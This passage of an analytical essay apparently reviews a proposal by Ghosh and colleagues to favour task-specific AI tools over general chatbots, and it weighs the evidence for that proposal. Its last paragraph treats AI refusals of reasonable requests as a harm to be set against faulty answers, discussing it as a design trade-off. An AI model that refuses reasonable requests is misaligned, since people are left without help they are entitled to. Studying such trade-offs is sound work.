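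They suggest tools for specific tasks, controls such as sliders and structured forms, and chatbots that offer several answers when a question has no single right one. Some companies already sell such products. Google's NotebookLM, for example, organises its answers around documents the user uploads and includes citations. Governments could encourage such designs through what they buy and fund.

This view is practical because comparing two designs cancels out everything they have in common. Someone choosing between a chatbot that gives one answer and one that gives three doesn't need to know the net benefit of all assistants. The evidence on tutoring and symptom checking supports the general idea. Instructions to give hints avoided the learning loss that plain GPT-4 caused, and assistants that interviewed people about their symptoms were more accurate.

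However, all of those comparisons are between chatbots. The weakest premise is that tools without a chat format would keep most of the benefit, and Ghosh and colleagues call for research to build and test such tools. In a table, they rate chatbots built on language models as strongly linked to all nine kinds of harm they list, and tools for specific tasks as strongly linked to none, but these ratings are judgments, not measurements. They also accept that conversation helps language learners, people with certain disabilities and people who struggle with ordinary software. For example, someone who doesn't know the name of their boiler's fault can describe the noise to a chatbot, but may not find the right box on a form.

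Comparing designs also requires a common unit. Suppose a new design prevents 100 faulty answers a day but refuses 300 more reasonable requests. Choosing it makes sense only if a faulty answer does more than three times as much harm as a refusal. Researchers would need to estimate only that ratio, not a total for the whole country, but they would still have to find out what happened to the people who got faulty answers and the people who were refused.
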